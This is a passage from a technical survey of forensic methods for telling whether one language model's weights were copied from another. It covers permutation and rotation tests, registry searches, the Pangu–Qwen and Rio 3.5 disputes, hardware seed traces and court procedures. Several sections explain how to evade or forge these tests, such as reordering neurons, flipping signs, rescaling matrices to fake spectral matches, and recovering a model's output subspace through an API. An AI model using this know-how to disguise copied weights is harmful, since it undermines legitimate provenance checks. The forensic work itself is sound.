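The examiner makes T copies of the reference model and shuffles the neurons in each copy's feed-forward layers, which leaves its outputs unchanged. The examiner then measures how similar the original and each copy are to the suspect model. If k copies are at least as similar to the suspect as the original is, the p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1), apart from a random rule for breaking ties.

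Before training, every ordering of the neurons is equally likely. If the training procedure treats all neurons alike, shuffling the initial weights would produce the same trained model with its neurons in the shuffled order. Each shuffled copy of the reference model is therefore as likely an outcome of its training as the original, so an independently trained suspect should fit the original order no better than any other. But in a fine-tuned copy, each neuron still resembles the neuron at the same position in the parent model, so the original order fits far better.

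The most common optimisers, including ordinary gradient descent and Adam, treat all neurons alike, whereas a procedure that set each neuron's learning rate according to its position would not. Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to cover dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Only one of the two models has to meet the assumptions, so a developer who knows how the reference model was trained doesn't have to trust the suspect model's developer. The p-value is valid whatever data either developer used.

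With 99 shuffled copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit with a faster version of the test. For each block, a program pairs every neuron in one model with a neuron in the other, choosing the pairing that makes their up-matrix weights most similar overall. It measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman correlation, and converts this to a p-value with the standard formula. The formula is appropriate because the shuffling argument guarantees that the order is completely random if the models are independent. The program then combines the p-values from all the blocks with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. The blocks count as separate evidence because someone could shuffle the neurons in each one without affecting the others.

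The test covered 21 models with LLaMA-7B's architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the program could represent normally. One of these pairs was LLaMA-2-7B and Llemma, which are separated by 750 billion tokens of further training. The original LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 0.92 on the heavy-tailed signature, had an unremarkable p-value of 0.60. The other 141 pairs were independent, but they came from only six or nine separate training runs (the paper gives both figures).

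Earlier researchers found the straight-line distance between two models' weights unreliable as a measure. It is sometimes larger for related pairs than for independent ones, so no single threshold works for every pair. Zhu and colleagues compared each pair's distance with the distances for shuffled copies of that pair, which separated related from independent pairs perfectly. They suggest that the shuffled copies put the distances on a common scale.

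They also trained two seven-billion-parameter models with the same OLMo architecture and dataset, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. Most studies of spectral fingerprints lack this comparison. At four points between 100 million and 18 billion training tokens, the faster test gave p-values from 0.64 to 0.82, so it found no sign of a relationship. This was only one pair of models early in training, but the test's main guarantee against false matches comes from the proof.

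An examiner can't use this method with spectral statistics. Shuffling neurons doesn't change singular values, so every shuffled copy would tie with the original and the p-value would be a random number. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about comparing outputs, which shuffling doesn't change either. This invariance prevents anyone from disguising a model's spectral statistics by reordering its neurons, but it also rules out this exact test, so examiners still need comparison models.

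The test is easy to evade by shuffling a copied model's neurons after fine-tuning, so that they no longer line up with the original's. Shuffling can hide a copy, but it can't make an independent model look like one. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that pairs the two models' neurons twice, once using the gate matrix's outputs and once using the up matrix's, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree.

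The second test has not been proven to give exact p-values, but its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The test still detected Vicuna as a relative of LLaMA-2-7B after any one of Vicuna's feed-forward layers was replaced with a newly trained layer twice as wide. However, reversing the sign of every row in the up matrix and every column in the down matrix should defeat the test, because the corresponding neurons would then look like opposites. An examiner could prevent this by ignoring the sign of the similarity.

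### P-values from random rotations

MDIR, the method of Zhang and Goldstein, converts its trace, here called c, to a p-value using a stronger assumption. If the models are independent, Zhang and Goldstein assume that every rotation between their embeddings is equally likely. They prove this for the case where one of the embedding tables consists of random, normally distributed numbers. For vectors with n entries, their bound is

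p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2)

The exponential is approximately the chance that a random rotation agrees this well with one particular reordering. MDIR picks the best of all n! reorderings, so the bound applies a Bonferroni correction, multiplying that chance by n!.

The formula explains why MDIR at first missed the copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a new tokenizer. For vectors with 896 entries, the bound falls below 1 only when the trace exceeds about 102, and the trace was only 94.5 early in the retraining. By the end of the retraining, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

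The assumption that trained embeddings are random normal numbers is only approximately true. The shuffling test is better justified, because AdamW's updates don't depend on the order of the neurons but do depend on rotation. Still, MDIR classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for model fingerprints, and any threshold from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same results.

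Zhang and Goldstein also trained four models of 291 million parameters, using two random seeds and two datasets. MDIR linked the models with the same seed even when their data differed, but did not significantly link models with different seeds. This is the correct result for a test of common origin, but two developers who used the same public training code, architecture and default seed might start from identical random weights without either copying the other. An examiner should therefore ask for both developers' seeds before treating a match as evidence of copying.

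Even when the p-value is 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, the chance of a wrong conclusion is larger, because someone could mislabel a file, the program could have a bug, or the accuser could supply an altered reference model. If one examination in 1,000 produces a false match through such an error, the likelihood ratio can't be much above 1,000, however small the p-value. Beyond that point, repeating the work with another program and a separately obtained copy of the reference model is more useful than a stronger statistical test.

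### Searching a large registry

When a developer has no particular suspect and searches a public registry for copies of its model, the chance of a false match grows with the number of comparisons. With a false-match rate of one in 1,000, a search of 1,000 unrelated models has a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. GATE's rate of 4.44% would produce about 83,000 false matches among the 1.86 million Hugging Face models that Laufer and colleagues catalogued. He and colleagues list accidental matches in large registries among the questions that still need study.

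To keep the chance of any false match in such a search below 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 3 in 100 million for each model. An examiner who relies on ranking against comparison models would need about 37 million of them. The shuffling test and MDIR can easily reach that level if their assumptions hold.

False matches in a registry also cluster by base model. If an unrelated base model resembles the reference, most of its fine-tunes and quantized versions will too. An examiner whose search flags 146 derivatives of one base model should count them as one resemblance and investigate the base model first.

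A search that always returns the closest candidate will return one even if the suspect was derived from none of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a behavioural test whose null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. For each prompt, the test shuffles the distance scores among the candidates to estimate how far ahead the closest one would be by chance. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that some candidates are closer than others, but this could be because their training data was similar to the suspect's.

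A practical search would have two stages. The developer could first narrow the candidates using spectral profiles, which are small enough to store for every model. Among 1,000 candidates, GATE would leave about 44 unrelated models and have a 90% chance of keeping a true relative. The developer could then run the shuffling test or MDIR on the remaining models. The second stage has to use different evidence, because another statistic based on the gate matrices' spectra might produce the same false matches. Relatives that GATE misses never reach the second stage, so the first threshold should be lower than one meant to support an accusation.

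The developer must also disclose how it found the match. A match at a false-match rate of one in 1,000 is fairly strong evidence against a suspect named in advance, but very weak evidence if the accuser compared 1,000 models and reported only the closest. Trying ten fingerprinting methods on one suspect and reporting the highest score creates the same problem on a smaller scale, so an examiner's report should list every model and method the examiner tried.

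## Public disputes over copied models

Most public accusations of copying have not included a false-match rate. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the investigations behind three well-known disputes as ad hoc, each depending on someone with the right skills happening to have free time. The accusation against Huawei relied more heavily on a spectral statistic than any other, citing a correlation of 0.927 between its Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

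### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. Huawei had said in its technical report that it trained the model from scratch, but the group alleged that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B, using the smaller model's weights to initialize the larger one. The paper lists six authors, but zhangxinyue (2025) describes a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

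The accusation rested on the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which carries almost the same information as spectral energy. Yoon and colleagues correlated these values across the two models' layers and got 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key matrices, 0.939 for the value matrices and 0.973 for the output matrices. The average, 0.927, is far above the scores of most pairs in their comparison of twelve models but only slightly above 0.9, the highest score within the Qwen family. Most of the Qwen models differ in size, so a shared recipe can probably produce a score nearly as high as Pangu's.

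Yoon and colleagues don't explain how they chose Qwen2.5-14B for comparison with Pangu. If they already suspected that model, the score is stronger evidence than if they compared Pangu with all eleven others and picked the closest.

They supported the accusation with two more comparisons. One was a documented case of upcycling, in which Alibaba turned the dense Qwen-1.8B into Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and the two models' profiles still looked alike. This shows that a profile can survive upcycling, but not that similar profiles reliably indicate it.

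Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves in the other comparison, which used the feed-forward matrices. This result could be more informative, because feed-forward matrices seem to separate unrelated models better than attention matrices do. However, Yoon and colleagues give no correlation for these curves and contrast them with only one other pair, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B. One dissimilar pair is not enough to show how the curves of unrelated models usually compare.

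The paper calls the probability of such a match arising independently "extremely low" but doesn't calculate it. It goes much further by accusing Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggesting that the model's main contributors probably knew, although even a perfect match between the weights could not show what any employee knew.

Huawei replied on 5 July through Noah's Ark Lab, its AI research division. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and described it as the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. The Decoder reports that Huawei claimed to have trained the model from scratch on those chips.

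The accusers also found a notice in Huawei's published code files reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that its team had referred to other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei used Qwen code, but much weaker evidence that it copied Qwen's weights, since developers often adapt an existing model's code and then train their own weights with it.

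### The accusers' further comparisons

The original GitHub post soon disappeared. sweetsky123 (2025), in *LLM-Fingerprint*, uploaded it again with additional results, and archived the new copy on 31 July.

The first addition was a comparison of biases, which are numbers that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B both have biases in their query, key and value steps, and in both models the bias profiles spike in the early layers and then settle. Qwen models up to version 2.5 had these biases, but Qwen3 and most other open models do not. If Huawei borrowed Alibaba's design, that would explain why Pangu has biases, but it would not explain the matching spike as easily. Few other developers use such biases, so there are few independent models that could show how unusual the matching spike is.

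The accusers' second addition was a comparison of the normalisation scales before each attention layer, which again showed similar profiles. Such similarity can be misleading because the scales usually start at 1. If they stay close to 1, the lists of scales from any two models will be nearly parallel. For example, two unrelated lists that each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 will have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. The accusers avoided this mistake by correlating standard deviations across layers, but the profiles of unrelated models can still follow the same trend with depth.

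The original paper left out biases and normalisation scales because they are easy to change. A difference in them is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated, but a similarity can still be evidence that they are related, so using them later was consistent with leaving them out at first.

The third addition examined the models' internal activations rather than their weights. The group ran the models on 1,000 batches of text, about 8 million tokens, and found that the size of the activations changed in a similar way from layer to layer. They acknowledged that activations normally grow with depth in models that normalise before each layer, so some of this similarity is expected from the architecture.

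The accusers argued that there were too many coincidences. This would be a strong argument if the resemblances were independent, but a single training recipe could influence the attention weights, feed-forward weights, biases, scales and activity together. In that case, the five resemblances might be little better evidence than one.

They also conceded that some other models overlap in their value and output matrices, the two types with Pangu's highest correlations. Without them, Pangu's average falls from 0.927 to about 0.90, the top of the range that Yoon and colleagues found within the Qwen family.

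The re-uploaded page mentions messages from people who claimed to work on the Pangu team and confirmed the accusation. The group could not verify who they were, so these messages add little evidence.

### How the same statistic performs on other models

When Chen and colleagues calculated the standard-deviation score for other models, at least three pairs of independently trained models scored above 0.927, including LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. If these results are correct, they refute the argument that only a copy could score as high as Pangu did.

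The comparison may not be fair, because those scores seem to be on a different scale. The usual formula would convert the three pairs' scores back to ordinary correlations between about 0.86 and 0.91. Pangu's 0.927 would then be slightly higher than all three, but lower than the 0.97 for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, two different-sized models from the same series. Either way, 0.927 is not far outside the range that two models can reach when neither is a copy of the other.

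The method has done better in other tests. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly on the public benchmark LeaFBench, and detected 99.2% of related pairs at a false-match rate of 1%. In the test of AWM by Zeng and colleagues, the same method detected only 75% at that rate, so its accuracy evidently depends heavily on which models are tested. Zhang and Goldstein point out that LeaFBench lacks pruned and upscaled models, so its results may not carry over to a case where a developer is accused of enlarging a model and then training it on trillions more tokens.

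That additional training also affects how to interpret a low or moderate score. Yoon and colleagues put it at 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Both figures far exceed the 500 billion tokens that separate Code Llama from LLaMA-2, so hardly any documented examples show what score a genuine descendant would get after so much training.

### Stronger tests of the Pangu accusation

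HonestAGI could have obtained better evidence from the start by comparing individual weights wherever the two models' matrices have the same shape. Unrelated models typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.01 or less, so Huawei would have found even a modest similarity much harder to explain than similar standard deviations. Yoon and colleagues report no such comparison.

Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, and the accusers say it was changed to hide copying. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, is well suited to this case because it can detect a copy that has a new tokenizer.

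MDIR also works on upcycled models. Zhang and Goldstein compared Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with Qwen1.5-1.8B, the model they identify as its parent, and got a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI developed independently, and found no significant match.

The MDIR paper includes Pangu Pro MoE in a grid of 25 models, but its text only lists the model among "models of unclear origin", with no p-value and no conclusion. The paper also says that the method is not designed to make direct accusations against anyone. A clearly stated result would have helped both sides. If MDIR found a match as strong as the one for the known upcycled model, a similar recipe could not explain it. If it found no match, the accusers would have to explain how so much of the profile survived when the alignment of the embeddings did not.

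The dispute has no agreed outcome. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Huawei had published the weights, and standard deviations are easy to calculate, so the obstacle was probably the lack of an examiner whom both sides would trust. Bin Adil and Aamir also recall that people argued for days about a score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs of models.

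modelDNA was built partly in response. It reports background scores alongside every result, and the strongest conclusion it reports is that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. In a test with 107 unrelated pairs, it produced no false positives. The highest probability it gave an unrelated pair was 0.66, and the lowest it gave a related pair was 0.94. However, modelDNA combines the standard-deviation profile with three other signals, including direct comparison of sampled weights, so these results don't show that the profile alone is reliable.

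In the Pangu case, the spectral statistic was a reason to examine two models more closely, but it was a poor basis for announcing that Huawei had copied one of them.

### Rio 3.5 and the claim of an exact mixture

Rio-3.5-Open-397B was released under the name of Rio de Janeiro's city government and presented as the work of IplanRIO. In June 2026 the developer Nex-AGI alleged in *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) that the model was an element-by-element merge of Nex-AGI's own Nex-N2 Pro, with a weight of about 0.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with a weight of about 0.4.

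This is easier to test than the claim that two profiles look alike, because it predicts every number in the file:

Rio = 0.6 × Nex + 0.4 × Qwen

For example, if a particular weight is 0.030 in Nex and 0.020 in Qwen, it should be about 0.026 in Rio. Subtracting Qwen from both sides gives an even more useful form:

Rio − Qwen = 0.6 × (Nex − Qwen)

Bin Adil and Aamir note that separate fine-tuning runs change a model's weights in nearly perpendicular directions. If someone had fine-tuned Rio from Qwen independently, its weight changes would therefore point in a different direction from Nex's. Under Nex-AGI's formula, Rio's changes would be parallel to Nex's and 60% as large.

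Researchers can estimate the mixing proportions quite accurately when they know the candidate parents. Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents. They estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from a small sample of the weights.

Fitting a mixture always gives some answer, even if the model isn't a merge. So Bin Adil and Aamir first find the single parent that fits best, then measure how much of the remaining error disappears when they add the other candidates. For an exact merge, nearly all of it does. The figure is around 40% for a merge that was later fine-tuned, and around 25% for an ordinary fine-tune that has relatives among the candidates. Their program therefore doesn't report a merge below 30%. Monarch-7B is a merge, but it reached only 21.9%, partly because the merging method had added a lot of random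 variation, so the program didn't certify it.

The result also depends on which candidate models are included in the fit. When the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B was left out, the fit gave a weight of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents. That weight reflected shared ancestry, not how the model was made. An examiner checking Nex-AGI's formula should therefore report the error remaining after the fit and also try other models from the same family. Nex-AGI has an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with the three checkpoints can repeat the calculation.

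Spectral statistics would not have helped much here. If Nex is itself a fine-tune of Qwen, as the matching shapes suggest, the spectra could confirm that Rio and Nex share a base but not show whether any of Rio came from Nex.

### Disputes that turned on other evidence

In June 2024 a GitHub user accused a group of Stanford students of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 in their project, Llama3-V. Both models answer questions about images. The telling evidence came from a behavioural test described by Zhang and Goldstein, in which people showed Llama3-V rare oracle-bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and checked whether it gave the corresponding modern characters. Bin Adil and Aamir treat it as established that the students copied a substantial part of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

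Zhang and Goldstein warn that independent models can give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. That objection is weaker here, because an independent model is unlikely to have learned to read obscure inscriptions. Success on such a test indicates some link between the models, but the link could be copied weights, training on the same unusual data, or training on the other model's answers. Comparing the weights could have shown whether they were copied.

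The September 2024 dispute over Reflection-70B was about a false description of how the model was developed. Its promoters had presented the model as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, members of the public discredited the claims by subtracting one set of weights from another. Subtraction suited this dispute because nobody had disguised the weights and the argument was about how the model differed from related models. Comparing spectra would have made those differences harder to see.

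Sometimes people object to a company's choice of base model, and more precise statistics would not resolve that kind of disagreement. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the coding company Cursor was criticized in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, as an example of the backlash companies can face for relying on Chinese models.

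### Secret weights

As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly used spectral statistics to accuse someone of taking secret weights from a company's servers. In the Pangu dispute, the accusation was of unacknowledged reuse, because Alibaba had already published the alleged source model.

Limited access to weights may partly explain the absence of public cases involving stolen secret checkpoints. A company that suspects theft needs the suspect's checkpoint to compare with its own, but the suspect may offer the model only through a paid interface or keep it for internal use. If the suspect publishes its checkpoint, the company can compare the two privately, but outsiders could not check the result unless the company let someone examine its secret weights. The absence of public cases is therefore not good evidence that such thefts have not happened. It also means that nobody has publicly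 tested these statistics on the kind of case where the stakes are highest.

### Recovering hardware from the same files

Published weights can also contain traces of the chips used to create them. Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026) reported such traces in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The traces matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts from export to China. Traces in earlier models from the same four companies matched the older Hopper generation.

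The method relies on the random numbers from which training starts. A program generates them from a number called a seed, so the same seed on the same setup always gives the same starting weights. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, explains that in PyTorch, a widely used training library, the arrangement of these numbers also depends on how many processing units the chip uses, much as dealing the same deck to a different number of players changes each hand. Hopper chips use 132 units, while Blackwell chips use 148 or 152, depending on the version.

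Training changes most of the starting weights beyond recognition, but some survive. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and arrangements for ones that reproduced the surviving values. With so many attempts, some will match fairly well by chance, and DePue estimated that the best of these would be about 8 standard deviations above the average. That estimate is slightly cautious, since the figure for normally distributed noise is closer to 7.3. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the average.

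He then reproduced the starting weights on physical chips. On a Blackwell B300, standard PyTorch regenerated 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched in every bit. A Hopper H100 could not reproduce them. On another Blackwell chip, he recovered all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

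DePue's method relies on the exact positions of individual numbers, not on singular values, so it would be less useful against a copy with reordered or rotated weights unless the examiner could first undo those changes.

The aim also differs, because a hardware trace indicates how someone created the weights, not which model they came from. Still, a recovered seed can be evidence of ancestry. DePue found that Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as Kimi K3, and suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are from the Hopper period, but a small part matches Blackwell, which suggests that Moonshot added something new to an older model.

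The same approach could in principle test Huawei's account of Pangu. If Huawei trained the model from scratch on Ascend chips, any surviving starting values should not match an NVIDIA arrangement. If it began with Qwen2.5-14B, some of Qwen's starting values might remain, and finding them would be very hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial. Failing to find them would prove little, because 13 trillion tokens of training could have erased them.

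The conclusions about Blackwell also have limits, because a developer could generate the starting weights on one type of chip and train on another. Specially configured AMD hardware could produce a similar arrangement, though DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The weights also can't be used to tell where the chips were. A Chinese company could have rented them in another country, so the traces don't prove that anyone broke export rules.

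### Tracing lineage without an accusation

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Cisco and the company VAIL, studied whether the origins of NVIDIA's Nemotron models remained visible after NVIDIA's further training. These origins are undisputed. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the company built some of the models from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and others from weights it had trained itself.

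The researchers used two methods. Cisco's method combines five signals from the weights. VAIL's runs each model on fixed text, approximates its behaviour with a matrix, and compares the sizes of that matrix's eigenvalues. For every Nemotron model, the researchers used each method to find the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. They looked at the nearest 15 of 184 models with Cisco's method and the nearest 100 of 1,159 with VAIL's.

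| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, from weights | Qwen share of neighbours, from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. To see whether this could be chance, the researchers shuffled the results among the groups 100,000 times. None of the shuffles produced an equally strong ordering for Cisco's method, and only one did for VAIL's. Several of the models are variants from one series, so the models are not fully independent and the test understates the uncertainty.

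The models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights are closer to Qwen than the catalogue average in behaviour, but not in weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave more like Qwen without passing on any weights. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation but can't rule out differences between the catalogues or chance. If the explanation is right, an examiner who relied on behaviour alone could mistake the influence of training data for inherited weights.

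Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry had an average of about three Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbours, compared with about two for models trained from NVIDIA's own weights. This difference would be a poor basis for claiming that any single model was copied, because individual counts ranged from one to five in both groups.

Chang and colleagues don't treat similarity as proof of descent. Cisco's standard for declaring two models related requires official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis. The standard also counts formal distillation as a relationship, although distillation by itself transfers no weights. Two examiners who define derivation differently could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether one model derives from another.

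## From a match to a finding of theft

A match strong enough to rule out independent training shows only that the two models share inherited weights. To support a finding of theft, the accuser must also show that the reference model came first, that the suspect's developer had access to it, and that no licence allowed the use. Most of that evidence comes from records rather than the finished models.

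### Which model came first

Most similarity scores are symmetric, so they can't show which model is the parent, and the accuser's own model could be the copy. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge this limit in their score and say that establishing direction requires metadata.

Comparing more models helps, because the distances between them can reconstruct a family tree, but not its root. Separate training runs change weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so the distances between related models roughly follow Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose models A and B are 3 units apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart. The right angle is at A, so the line of descent between B and C passes through A. But A could be the parent of both, or the descent could run from B to A to C, or from C to A to B. Thakur and Khoury mention MoTHer, a 2025 method by Horwitz and colleagues for recovering model family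 trees, which needs a collection of checkpoints rather than just a pair.

Intermediate checkpoints can show which model came first. Developers save them regularly during training in case a machine fails, so whoever trained the original model should have a series running from random weights to the finished version. In the earliest checkpoints, the spectral statistics should be close to the values predicted from each matrix's shape. The suspect model should be closest to the checkpoint it branched off from. If the accuser never released that checkpoint, the match is also evidence that someone had access to the accuser's private files.

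Someone who copied only the finished model has no series of training checkpoints. They could fake one by blending the finished weights with random numbers, but a half-and-half blend would probably be a very poor language model, while a real checkpoint from halfway through training is usually quite good. If the training logs record the data order, random seeds and learning rates, the examiner can run a stricter check by restarting training from one checkpoint and seeing whether it reproduces the next, apart from small differences due to hardware. Thakur and Khoury point out that proof-of-learning, a formal version of this check, requires training records that already-released checkpoints lack.

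The dates on computer files are easy to change, so the developer needs an independent record of when each checkpoint existed. It can hash each checkpoint on the day it saves the file and send the hash to a timestamping service. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If the examiner later hashes the file and gets the same result, the file existed by the date of the timestamp. Fine-tuning changes a model's hash, but that doesn't matter here because the developer is dating its own files, not searching for copies.

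A dated hash proves that a party had the file by that date, but not that they trained the model, since a thief could timestamp a stolen file. A dated series of checkpoints that begins with random weights is much better evidence of authorship, particularly if the examiner can use the logs to repeat part of the training.

### Access and permission

If the reference model was public, anyone could have downloaded it after its release, so access is rarely in dispute. If it was secret, a match too strong for coincidence implies that the weights reached the suspect model's developer, but doesn't show how. An employee might have taken them, or the developer might have received a leaked copy from someone who lied about its origin. Server logs, records of large file transfers and employment histories are the usual evidence for telling these cases apart.

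The same similarity score could reflect permitted use of one model and a breach of contract for another, depending on their licences. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the weights and sell the result if they keep the required notices and mark the files they changed. So even if Huawei did build Pangu from that model, the fault would be omitting credit and misrepresenting the model's origin, not using the weights. Meta's stricter licence for LLaMA 2 forbids using the model or its outputs to improve most other language models.

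### Manufacturing a match in stable rank

The accuser's evidence is also worth little if someone could have manufactured the match. For stable rank this is very easy. Let R be the sum of the squared singular values other than the largest. If someone changes the largest to t, the stable rank becomes

1 + R/t²

To reach a chosen stable rank s, which must be above 1 and below the current value, they set

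t = √(R / (s − 1))

A matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 has R = 2² + 1² = 5 and a stable rank of 21/16, or about 1.31. Raising the largest singular value to t = √(5/0.2) = 5 lowers the stable rank to 30/25 = 1.2.

The change can be small relative to the whole matrix. A random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 2.56 and a stable rank of about 1,024. Raising only the largest singular value to 5.80 lowers the stable rank to 200, but the altered matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original.

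Enlarging a singular value this way usually changes the model's outputs. In a gated layer, someone can avoid that by multiplying one neuron's weights in the up matrix by some factor and dividing its weights in the down matrix by the same factor. For a random matrix with the shape of LLaMA-2-7B's up matrix, a factor of 10 lowers the stable rank from about 1,580 to about 108. Larger factors bring it arbitrarily close to 1, so any value in between is possible. By doing this in every block, someone could match another model's layer profile, provided its values are all lower than those of their own model. The two profiles would then have a correlation of 1 even if the models shared no weights.

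More complete forgeries are possible in the attention layers. An invertible change to a head's value matrix can give it any 128 positive singular values, and a compensating change to the output matrix keeps the model's outputs the same. If the singular values are copied from another model's head, all five spectral statistics of the two value matrices would match.

An accuser could do this to the reference model before handing it over, which is another reason to insist on a reference checkpoint with an independently dated hash. A direct comparison of weights would also expose the forgery. Giving two matrices the same singular values doesn't align their directions, so the forger would have to copy the weights to fake a high cosine similarity.

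### Inspecting a closed model

All of this assumes the examiner has the suspect's weights. If the developer offers the suspect model only through an interface, the accuser may need to go to court to get the weights. In US federal lawsuits, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side ask the other to produce electronically stored information for inspection, testing or sampling. If the other side refuses, the accuser can ask the judge to order it to comply. The claim must be plausible enough to reach this stage, so the accuser usually needs some evidence already, from the interface, records or former employees.

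Both developers will want to keep their weights secret from each other. Rule 26 lets the judge limit who sees trade secrets, and in software cases the parties often agree that only outside lawyers and experts may read the source code, on a computer with no internet connection. The judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. That expert could load both checkpoints onto an isolated machine, run a program both sides had approved, and take away only the scores.

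Spectral statistics suit this arrangement well. A stable-rank profile of a model like LLaMA-2-7B is only 224 numbers, too few to reconstruct its nearly seven billion weights, so a developer that refused to let the weights leave its premises might agree to release the profile. The neutral expert still has to calculate the profile, because a party could easily submit false numbers.

The expert must also check that the file is the model the public has been using, because the developer could hand over a checkpoint that wasn't derived from the accuser's model. As a first check, the expert can send the same prompts to the submitted model and the public interface and compare the responses, although the developer may have replaced the public model since the dispute began. The accuser should therefore save dated responses early and ask the court to order the developer to preserve old checkpoints.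 Such an order may be hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or assets in the country.

### What an interface reveals

An accuser without the weights file can still learn something about the suspect model's final matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, this matrix turns a vector of 4,096 entries into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the model then converts to probabilities. The scores therefore always lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace determined by the final matrix.

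For example, a model with three tokens and vectors of two entries might have a final matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A vector (a, b) then produces scores of a, b and a + b. The third score is always the sum of the other two, so scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 cannot have come from this model.

The final normalisation step adds another constraint. Suppose it scales every vector to length 1, then multiplies the first entry by 2 and the second by 1. The resulting entries, a and b, always satisfy (a/2)² + b² = 1, which is the equation of an ellipse. Scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 2.0 satisfy both conditions. Scores of 1, 1 and 2 satisfy only the first, since 1/4 + 1 = 1.25.

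An accuser who knows its own final matrix and normalisation scales can test whether the suspect's outputs fit them, provided that both models use the same vocabulary. However, these tests need token probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer and fewer interfaces provide them. One reason is presumably security, because anyone who collects enough probabilities can recover the subspace and build another model that has it. The ellipse is harder to recover because the number of queries needed grows with the cube of the vector size. For vectors of 4,096 entries, the cube is about 69 billion.

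The signature that Finlayson and colleagues introduced in June 2026 needs only the ranking of the tokens from most to least likely. A model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. For a random matrix with seven tokens and three-entry vectors, they counted 352 feasible rankings out of 5,040, or 7%, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the matrix grows. Linear programming can check whether any vector would produce a given ranking from the candidate's final matrix. If none would, the ranking didn't come from that matrix.

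This can work even if an interface does not publish rankings. If it lets users ban tokens, they can record the most likely token, ban it, and repeat the query to find the next.

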